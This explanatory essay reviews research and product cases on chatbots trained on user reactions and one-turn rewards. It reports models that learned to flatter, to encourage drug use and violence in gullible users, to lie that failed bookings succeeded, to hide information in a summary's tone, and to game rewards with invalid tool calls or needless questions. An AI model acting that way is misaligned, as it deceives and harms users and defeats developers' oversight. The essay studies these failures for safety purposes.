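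The researchers also tested what happens when approval depends on simulated outcomes. In their simulated loan office, an agent rewrites each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and the loan decision is based only on the rewritten text. They built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the decisions. In the original experiment, a language model rated only the rewritten text. In the new one, a frozen model, which did not learn during the experiment, made the loan decision from the text, and the agent's approval depended on how good that decision was. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone, so multi-step hacking returned even though the training was still myopic.

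The agent only had to learn how to influence the frozen model, which didn't have to cooperate, and the outcome the agent exploited was just one step ahead. A chatbot trained on users' reactions could learn to influence them in much the same way. The parallel is imperfect because the loan data guaranteed that the hack would be rewarded, whereas nobody knows in advance how often influencing a user brings more reward than helping them.

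### How influence could build up without credit

The small effects of single replies could still add up, although no reply ever earned anything for the total.

Repeated retraining is one way a one-turn reward could still favour influencing the user. In the safest version of Bob's case, the horizon is one and each action is judged by Bob as he is just before it. The natural Bob gives −100 to being shown conspiracy theories, so the system leaves him alone. But if he has become a conspiracy theorist for any reason, he gives +100, and the same objective strongly favours showing him more to keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob may simply say again that he wants to stay as he is. A developer that retrains on feedback from people its product has already affected risks collecting answers like this. Retraining can also be frequent.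 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has retrained about every five hours.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies the idea to whole populations. Models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them in their output, and learn them again from people who have read that output. The paper's hypothesis is that this loop reduces the diversity of opinion and may eventually lock in false beliefs. No stage of the loop requires rewarding a model for the long-term effects of its output.

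Retraining can also lengthen the horizon over which a system optimizes, but only when the measure being optimized already includes later outcomes. Suppose a video service predicts how long each recommendation will keep a user watching during the session, and always picks the video with the highest prediction. Although it chooses one video at a time, its predictions include what the user will watch afterwards under the service's current behaviour. After each update, the service collects data on its improved behaviour and uses them to improve its predictions. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is the same procedure as policy iteration, a standard method of long-horizon reinforcement learning. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, it converges on the same solution.

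They conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is the longest horizon in the metrics it optimizes. This supports the small-step view when the reward really covers only one turn, because a thumbs-up on a single reply doesn't measure any later behaviour that retraining could exploit, while a reward for the user coming back the next day does.

Even without retraining, a chatbot that keeps notes or very long conversations answers today's question using last month's exchanges, including the views it encouraged then. The model's own stated beliefs can also change. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted 54.7 per cent of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. xAI's Grok 4 shifted 27.2 per cent on political issues after reading texts from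 the opposing side. A user and a chatbot with a long shared history could therefore change each other's views, and a developer who examined only single replies from a fresh copy of the model would miss it.

The third route is selection between versions of a model. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. For instance, a news service can make its predictions more accurate by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive to drive readers away may be present but hidden, meaning that the learner behaves as if it did not exist. Myopic training is one way to hide it. They examined whether it stays hidden when other parts of the training procedure change.

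In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by half a point and lowers the reward on the next move by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. A myopic agent should still defect, and in this test defecting is the desired behaviour, because cooperation would show that the agent was giving up immediate reward to get more later.

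Ordinary myopic algorithms almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. The rewards stayed the same and each learner was still myopic, but with large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often cooperated. The selection step compared learners after their earlier moves had affected their current rewards, so it favoured those whose past behaviour had put them in a good position.

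Q-learning failed in some runs even without a selection loop. The algorithm kept a running average of the reward from each action. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a starting point that the researchers had set up to make this possible. This happened because the agent's consecutive moves were correlated. An agent that seldom changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −½. Its averages can then make cooperation look as good as defection, even though switching to defection would earn more reward on any given move.

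Flattery could benefit from a similar correlation. A chatbot that flatters at every turn is usually talking to someone it has already flattered. If the user's good mood carries over, each flattering reply is rewarded partly for the effect of earlier ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeatedly improving chatbots in a live product, gives some evidence that this can happen. The team found that reward models trained on user signals gave too much weight to sentiment or satisfaction from earlier turns and too little to the quality of the last reply, and judged these models unsuitable for direct optimization.

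Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more, so some change in the readership and its interests was bound to occur. They tested whether population-based training, which selects among learners, would increase that change. With this training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the mix of readers and their interests changed faster. At accuracies above 60 per cent, it also caused more change than an equally accurate ordinary recommender. At lower accuracies it caused less, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive to influence readers.

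These environments are very simple, and none contains a chatbot. But a chatbot company also runs a selection loop if it tries several versions on live users and keeps the one with the best ratings after a few weeks. Even if each version learned only from one-turn rewards, a version that happened to make its users easier to please could win the comparison.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests, though with small populations and very short intervals the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work in the news simulation, and they suggest that the copies had become so different that each required different behaviour. A chatbot company could similarly assign users to a different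 version each week, but this might fail for the same reason if users had changed in different ways.

### Do small effects wash out?

An optimist can respond that one message has very little effect on anyone. People forget what they read and hear other opinions, so the effect of one message may wear off before the next adds to it.

How much builds up depends on how much persists. Suppose each conversation moves a user by one unit in some direction, and a fraction ρ of the accumulated change survives until the next conversation. The total approaches

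1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1 / (1 − ρ).

The total never exceeds 2 units if half survives, but approaches 20 if 95 per cent survives. The calculation also assumes that every push is in the same direction. Random pushes would largely cancel out, as most of a chatbot's incidental effects probably do. Pushes that training has reinforced are less likely to cancel, because the same kinds of change in users keep earning the reward.

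The best evidence on how long a chatbot's influence lasts comes from people who showed delusional thinking. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a statistical model to their chat logs. Users influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots' influence on users lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was from the chatbots' earlier messages on their own later ones, which kept delusions going over long stretches of conversation. This is evidence against the influence fading quickly in vulnerable users. Most people may well be harder to influence, and logs chosen because something went wrong are weak evidence of how often it does.

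*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses language models that developers repeatedly retrain on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. It finds that a relatively small amount of high-quality real data keeps the process stable. A simple example shows why. If a tenth of each new training set comes from a fixed source and the rest from the previous model, each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model and the source. After 20 rounds, only about 12 per cent of the original gap is left.

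A chatbot developer could use the same principle by mixing some stable human judgements into every round of training on reactions. This works because the model cannot change those judgements, so they would have to come from people the chatbot has not affected, or have been recorded before it could affect the people making them. Reactions from regular users do not qualify, however many there are, because those users may have changed along with the model.

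## What have experiments with one-turn user feedback found?

In theory, a one-turn reward does nothing to stop a harmful reply that pleases the user immediately. Williams and colleagues tested this by training chatbots on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In two of their four settings, each conversation lasted a single turn, so the reward for a reply depended only on the user's first reaction. The chatbots still learned to encourage drug use, theft and political violence.

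### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot was never given the same one twice.

In each round of training, the chatbot replied to a fresh batch of openings. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers gave a thumbs up to the top sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs down to the bottom sixteenth (ten of each out of 160), and discarded the rest. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the replies in the thumbs-up conversations more probable and those in the thumbs-down conversations less probable. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

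The two one-turn settings were therapy talk and political questions. In therapy talk, the user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger, and is tempted to give in to it. In political questions, the user asks for the chatbot's opinion in a way that reveals their own. Each conversation ends after one reply and one rating.

The other two settings had two turns, and the score covered both, so the first reply also got credit for the user's second reaction. In booking assistance, the chatbot tries to reserve something with a tool that always fails, and the user cannot see the error. In action advice, the user wonders whether to do something risky for the first time, such as skipping medication. Another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after reading the reply. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to give higher ratings afterwards.

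### What the chatbots learned

Before training, the model behaved well except for some lapses in action advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In therapy talk, the trained model told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. In political questions, it praised Stalin to a user who had asked whether leaders sometimes need to use force.

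The simulated users' average ratings show how strongly the training favoured such replies:

| Setting | Turns | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Political questions | 1 | 6.76 | 9.62 |
| Booking assistance | 2 | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | 2 | 8.35 | 9.50 |

In booking assistance, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, although the error message included an instruction not to give false information. It also learned to talk users out of booking, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. In action advice, it learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

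Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful. A different training algorithm gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. The problem is therefore not specific to one model or algorithm, although all these models are small by 2026 standards.

Some of the behaviour also spread to settings a model had not been trained on. The model trained on therapy talk scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the model trained on them directly. The one trained on action advice scored 7.68 on booking assistance, where it consistently lied about bookings. But training on political questions hardly changed the therapy-talk ratings, which were 4.54 afterwards.

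Williams and colleagues call all this feedback gaming, which means getting positive feedback through flattery, deception or manipulation instead of a better reply. They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper change in what the user wants, whereas their models mostly exploited preferences that the simulated users already had. In therapy talk, the users designed to be exploitable gave positive feedback only when the model encouraged whatever they were tempted to do, whether or not the reply had convinced them.

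The one-turn settings therefore show that a one-turn reward can produce dangerous flattery, but not that a model will learn to change someone's mind to get a better rating. Action advice comes closer to showing this, because the reply affects what the user does and therefore how the user feels later, but it has two turns. In therapy talk, an outside rater with the same tastes as the simulated users would have reinforced the same replies. Williams and colleagues did not train matching models on a disinterested rater's scores, so their results do not show how much of the harm came from letting the user be the judge.

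### Singling out a minority

Many people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction would presumably prefer honest help to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore included two kinds of user in the therapy conversations. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll explains that "gameable" users give a thumbs up when the chatbot validates what they want to do, even if it is harmful, while the others prefer compassionate replies that set boundaries and encourage them to grow. The chatbot also saw a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as easily convinced or dependent on its advice, and the others as independent.

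Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both versions sent the same message, but the model suggested that the independent Mateo look for the causes of his anger and recommended that the gullible one shout more often.

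The ratings show why training favoured this split. A model trained only on gameable users got 8.61 from them but 1.42 from independent users, who had given the original model 6.79. Flattering everyone would therefore have sharply lowered the average rating in a population that was 98 per cent independent. The model trained on the mixed population got 6.50 from gameable users and 7.14 from independent ones, and both groups rated it higher than the original. Weighted by their shares of the population, the average rating rose from 6.74 to 7.13, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a modest improvement.

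In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues say that harmful behaviour towards gameable users hardly depended on what share of users they made up. The effect may have been somewhat weaker when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, since their ratings rose about half as far as when everyone was. The researchers also argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5 per cent of its training data. If so, a product with more users would be more exposed to the problem even if the share of gameable users stayed the same.

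The profiles, however, made the chatbot's task easy by nearly identifying which users to exploit. Williams and colleagues ran four more versions of therapy talk with other cues, in which half of the users were gameable. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first.

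The other three versions had no profiles. When the users' opening messages differed fairly clearly, the model again learned quickly. When the differences were subtle, it struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but did better with two, because it could also see how the user responded. In the last version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so only the later conversation could reveal who was gameable. In the last two versions, 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users.

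These checks only partly answer the objection, because half of the users in them were gameable. The ratings suggest roughly how much harder the task would be if only 2 per cent were. Validating a gameable user gained about 4.3 points over the original model's reply, and validating an independent user lost about 5.4. Harmful validation therefore raises the expected rating only if the model is at least 55 per cent sure that the user is gameable. A weak hint is enough for that when half of all users are gameable, but when 2 per cent are, the hint must be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among others. A written profile could easily contain a hint that strong, but a single ambiguous message probably would not.

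The extra turn helped the model partly by giving it more information about the user. A real chatbot trained with a short horizon can still get such information from a long conversation or a stored memory.

### Why benchmarks and safety data did not help much

Developers normally test a chatbot before releasing it. Williams and colleagues tried three public benchmarks. The first measures how much the accuracy of the model's quiz answers shifts when the user suggests that an answer is right or wrong. The second measures how much the model's comments on a poem, argument or solution change when the user gives an opinion of it or claims to have written it. The third has the model complete each of 400 sentences 25 times and measures the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Higher scores are worse on all three.

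| Model | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

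The benchmarks partly detected the harm in the models from the one-turn settings when every user was gameable, but a rise from 0.14 to 0.21 is too small to suggest that a chatbot would recommend heroin. They did not detect the harm in the model that targeted 2 per cent of users, which scored slightly better than the original. The benchmark prompts contain no profiles of gullible people, so they don't trigger the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect that adding such profiles would make the results look much worse. They think a developer could feasibly run regular tests with each user's stored memory, but that these would still miss some of the harm.

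For the last row of the table, the researchers tried to prevent the problem by mixing existing safety data into every round of training. This data included HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices between replies. Even when the safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly in some settings. In therapy talk, the model stayed harmful but got the best toxicity and quiz scores in the table, so a developer might have concluded that the safety data had worked.

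Given this result, stabilizing repeated training with human judgements that the chatbot cannot influence would probably require those judgements to cover the same kinds of conversation as the users' reactions. Otherwise, a model can satisfy judgements about ordinary prompts and still flatter gameable users, as long as it can tell the two situations apart. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to filter out harmful training examples, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

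Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably have exposed the problem either. The researchers asked a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users to write down its reasoning before replying. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting someone's weaknesses, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the user's profile said that thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine, and the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Training had never included written reasoning, so the distortion was a side effect of rewarding the replies. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

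### Did a longer horizon make things worse?

In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues extended the horizon to up to 10 turns. They saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns. But training was unstable, and they concluded that their method was not good enough at optimizing over many steps. They still expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves.

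The way their method assigns credit may partly explain this. It ranks whole conversations and then treats every reply in a good conversation as a good example. In a ten-turn conversation, one bad reply can count as good because the other nine earned high ratings. Some settings also left little room for improvement. On political questions, one-turn training had already reached 9.62 out of 10, so planning could have added at most 0.38 points.

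The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether short horizons prevent additional harm, but it does show that a great deal of harm can still occur with them. Unlike the hacks in the MONA experiments, flattery in therapy conversations needs no preparation, so a short horizon does not prevent it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn training more successfully, but it did not use the patient's own reaction as the score. Instead, the score came from a reward model that had learned which replies clinical psychologists prefer. The study trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer and larger open model, to act as a counsellor. In the single-turn version, the model wrote one reply to a recorded conversation. In the multi-turn version, it wrote up to four replies to a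 simulated patient, and each reply got credit for the average score of them all.

The reward model's score kept rising in both single-turn and multi-turn training, while performance on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, improved and then declined. In single-turn training, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.39 near the end. The model had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. The model also asked several questions at once and replaced open questions with lists of options. Some of the same habits appeared in multi-turn training, along with exaggerated praise for what the patient had said. Baldo and colleagues had thought that the reward model might penalize repetition if it was given the model's earlier replies, but including them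 did not prevent the reward hacking.

These habits are much milder than encouraging a relapse. The reward model represented psychologists' general preferences, so identifying which patients were easy to please would have done little to increase the counsellor's reward. The study is evidence that single-step reward hacking also happens with expert raters, and that a longer horizon does not remove it. It is weaker evidence about strategies that take several turns, because the researchers identified the habits with a language model that had to describe each one so that a judge could recognize it in a single reply. This method would probably miss a strategy in which every reply looked harmless.

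Baldo and colleagues also tested whether developers can catch hacks that fit into one reply, which is one of the main practical arguments for a short horizon. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 replies and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then subtracted half a point for each such habit in later replies. With these penalties, the single-turn model averaged 3.84 near the end of training instead of 3.39. The researchers also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the known habits, but the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the model learned mostly different habits. Developers can apparently find many single-reply hacks, but they may have to keep looking throughout training.

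### How realistic were the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues did not use real people as users in their study. They explain that repeatedly releasing new versions to real people would have been very costly and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. That result supports the general claim that training can teach a model to deceive the people who judge it, but it does not show that ordinary users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal.

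A more serious objection is that the researchers wrote the gameable users' preferences. If a simulated user rewards encouragement to gamble, a successful training algorithm should eventually produce it. Williams and colleagues reply that this outcome was not guaranteed, because the original model almost never behaved this way and training could find better-rated replies only by random sampling. How quickly the algorithm overcame the model's safety training is therefore a real finding, even if the direction of the change was predictable.

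Williams and colleagues also argue that the simulated feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, since 2 per cent was enough to produce harmful behaviour. People may reward agreement with their own views, or react before the harm becomes apparent. Some may want to teach a chatbot bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues add that users could accidentally train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile. The booking assistance result doesn't depend on unusual users, because nobody can penalize a lie about a booking until they discover it.

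How often this would happen outside the simulation is much less clear. The researchers concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as are harmful actions that consistently lead to better ratings. Their simulation also rated every reply before selecting the best and worst, while real feedback is rare and inconsistent. If hearts were as rare as on Meta's chatbot (0.1 per cent of messages) and 2 per cent of them came from gameable users, one message in 50,000 would get a heart from such a user, and many of those hearts would be for harmless replies. But a service that handled 100 million messages a day would still collect about 2,000 of these hearts, which may be enough for a model to learn from. Williams and colleagues say that only experiments in real use could establish whether and how often such behaviour emerges there.

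## What happened when products were trained on user reactions?

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have trained models on real users' reactions and published some of the results. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It flattered people so much that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post that Fortune quoted. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

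OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

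OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy. It believed the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

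A modest change in the balance between the primary signal and users' ratings could have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid reply 3 points and a flattering one 1, while users' ratings give the candid reply 0 and the flattering one 3. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3, the candid reply wins by 2.1 to 1.6. If both have a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 2.0 to 1.5. Anything that dilutes the primary signal can therefore change which reply wins, even if users' preferences stay the same.

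Some accounts attribute the sycophancy more directly to user feedback. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a system that learned to please the customer immediately instead of helping. These accounts may be right, but neither of OpenAI's posts compares versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs data. The case is good evidence that rewarding user reactions contributed to sycophancy in a major product, but only weak evidence of how much it contributed.

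The update also passed most of OpenAI's checks. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

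The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it partly measured the same user ratings the model was trained to earn. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should get better ratings whether it has become more helpful or more flattering.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release, which supports the view that developers can find hacks that fit into a single reply. But this flattery was easy to see, and a model that flattered only a vulnerable minority, as in the simulations where 2 per cent of users were gameable, could have stayed in use for much longer.

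### How OpenAI has used feedback since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The post gives no details of the change.

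OpenAI added that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It presents return rates as a measure of success, not a training reward, but choosing between model versions by that measure would still favour whatever brings people back, including dependence.

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that GPT-4o did so well with users largely because OpenAI had trained it on their choices between two replies. ChatGPT displayed these comparisons millions of times a day. OpenAI called the method LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers still used the signals in later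 updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

These choices are a different signal from the thumbs data in the April update. As with the crowdworkers' comparisons in Anthropic's early training, a generous mood should not affect the choices much, but flattery still can if it makes only the flattering reply look better. After the April update, the newsletter Interconnects argued that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, especially if that person is a user. It also called the question understudied.

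Commercial pressure encourages companies to train on user reactions. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects to improve ChatGPT. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, he also argued in his memo that OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards such as LM Arena. LM Arena scores models by which of two replies users prefer.

OpenAI's published work in 2026 puts more emphasis on reasons and written standards. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected a crowd's preferences among replies to contested prompts, along with explicit criteria, so that researchers can see why people preferred a reply. In March, Guo and Wolfe released tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

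OpenAI updated that document in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what someone really wants. If a user might later regret an angry email, for example, the model may say so but should leave the decision to the user. This is a reasonable way to handle the conflict between what a person wants now and what they may want later, but it sets a standard for replies and does not settle which reactions OpenAI should use as rewards.

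InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news item, gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5, released later in 2025. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent with GPT-5. Excessive agreement also fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. These figures suggest that a developer can reduce sycophancy considerably, but they don't show whether a different use of feedback was responsible.

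### Meta's test with hearts

Meta published a cleaner test of a reaction reward. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. In each training step, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one. The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

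| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Real users gave more hearts to the optimized versions, though hearts remained rare. The original version got about 1,000 hearts per million replies, and the most heavily optimized one got about 1,280, an increase of about 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 19 to 37 per cent). For the middle version, the interval runs from less than 1 to about 19 per cent, so its true gain may have been slight.

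The tone changed most. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, and they considered it mainly useful for tone and style. It sometimes penalized proper refusals too. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset those penalties.

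The most heavily optimized version also learned to end conversations for no reason. In one example, it answered a series of gibberish messages by repeatedly saying goodbye and wishing the user well. In the data used to train P[Love], messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. Some of those hearts were presumably thanks for help several turns earlier, but they raised the reward for the farewell. A signal attached to a single reply therefore still carried information about the whole conversation.

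One would also expect this hack from a short horizon. Rewarding long conversations would have strongly discouraged the chatbot from saying goodbye, whereas this chatbot gave up all later turns for a slightly better chance of a heart now. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that a one-turn reward gives a model little incentive to keep people talking. They also show that the reward can make individual replies worse, since the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent at the higher weight.

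Part of that downside may come from how the researchers combined the rewards. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so replies to the prompts used for hearts weren't also scored for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A helpfulness model would presumably give a goodbye a high score at the end of a conversation and a low score in response to a greeting.

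The researchers found the goodbyes by reading replies and then counting how often one word appeared. They warn that manual inspection is hard to scale and could miss subtler changes, especially because users, not researchers, define what the reward measures. Their tests covered tone, helpfulness and safety, but not effects on users' beliefs or choices. Users may have given more hearts in relationship support because they felt better supported, because the chatbot agreed with them more, or both.

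P[Love] can also influence which models users get, even if developers don't train on it. Across ten earlier model versions that Meta had not trained directly for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the prediction, alongside other checks, to block releases that would please users less. They chose hearts partly because people whose first-day conversations contained a higher share of them were more likely to be active the following week. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active. A developer could therefore select for retention indirectly, even if training credits each reply only for the user's immediate reaction.

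### Cursor's case for real users

Cursor's experience with its coding model, Composer, is more encouraging. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that can release a new version as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model's parameters. It tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. Because the cycle is so short, the model learns almost entirely from reactions to its own recent behaviour, unlike the models trained on old ChatGPT logs.

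In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, a measure of how often its edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The drop in complaints could come from better code or from a more reassuring description of the same code. Tone probably has less effect on whether an edit stays, so the two results together are stronger evidence of a real improvement, although an edit can also stay because nobody has checked it.

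Composer learned to exploit the training loop too. It reads files and runs programs by issuing structured commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less probable. Something else must then become more probable, because the probabilities add up to 1. Training never penalized broken calls because Cursor discarded those examples. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

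In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring questions no matter how rarely the model edited anything. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

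Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live use increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users who are trying to get work done "are less forgiving". They say each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

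Their own examples only partly support this. Both hacks worked by keeping a bad outcome out of the reward, so any annoyance users felt did not count against the model. Cursor discovered the clarifying-questions hack through its monitoring, not through complaints. Still, both hacks made the product less useful in ways users could notice, which gave the company a good chance of finding them.

The argument is much weaker for flattery, because the users best placed to report the hack may enjoy it. A programmer will probably complain if their code crashes, but someone who is told their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up, as users in OpenAI's A/B test apparently did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. The reward may then no longer truly capture what users want, which the argument requires.

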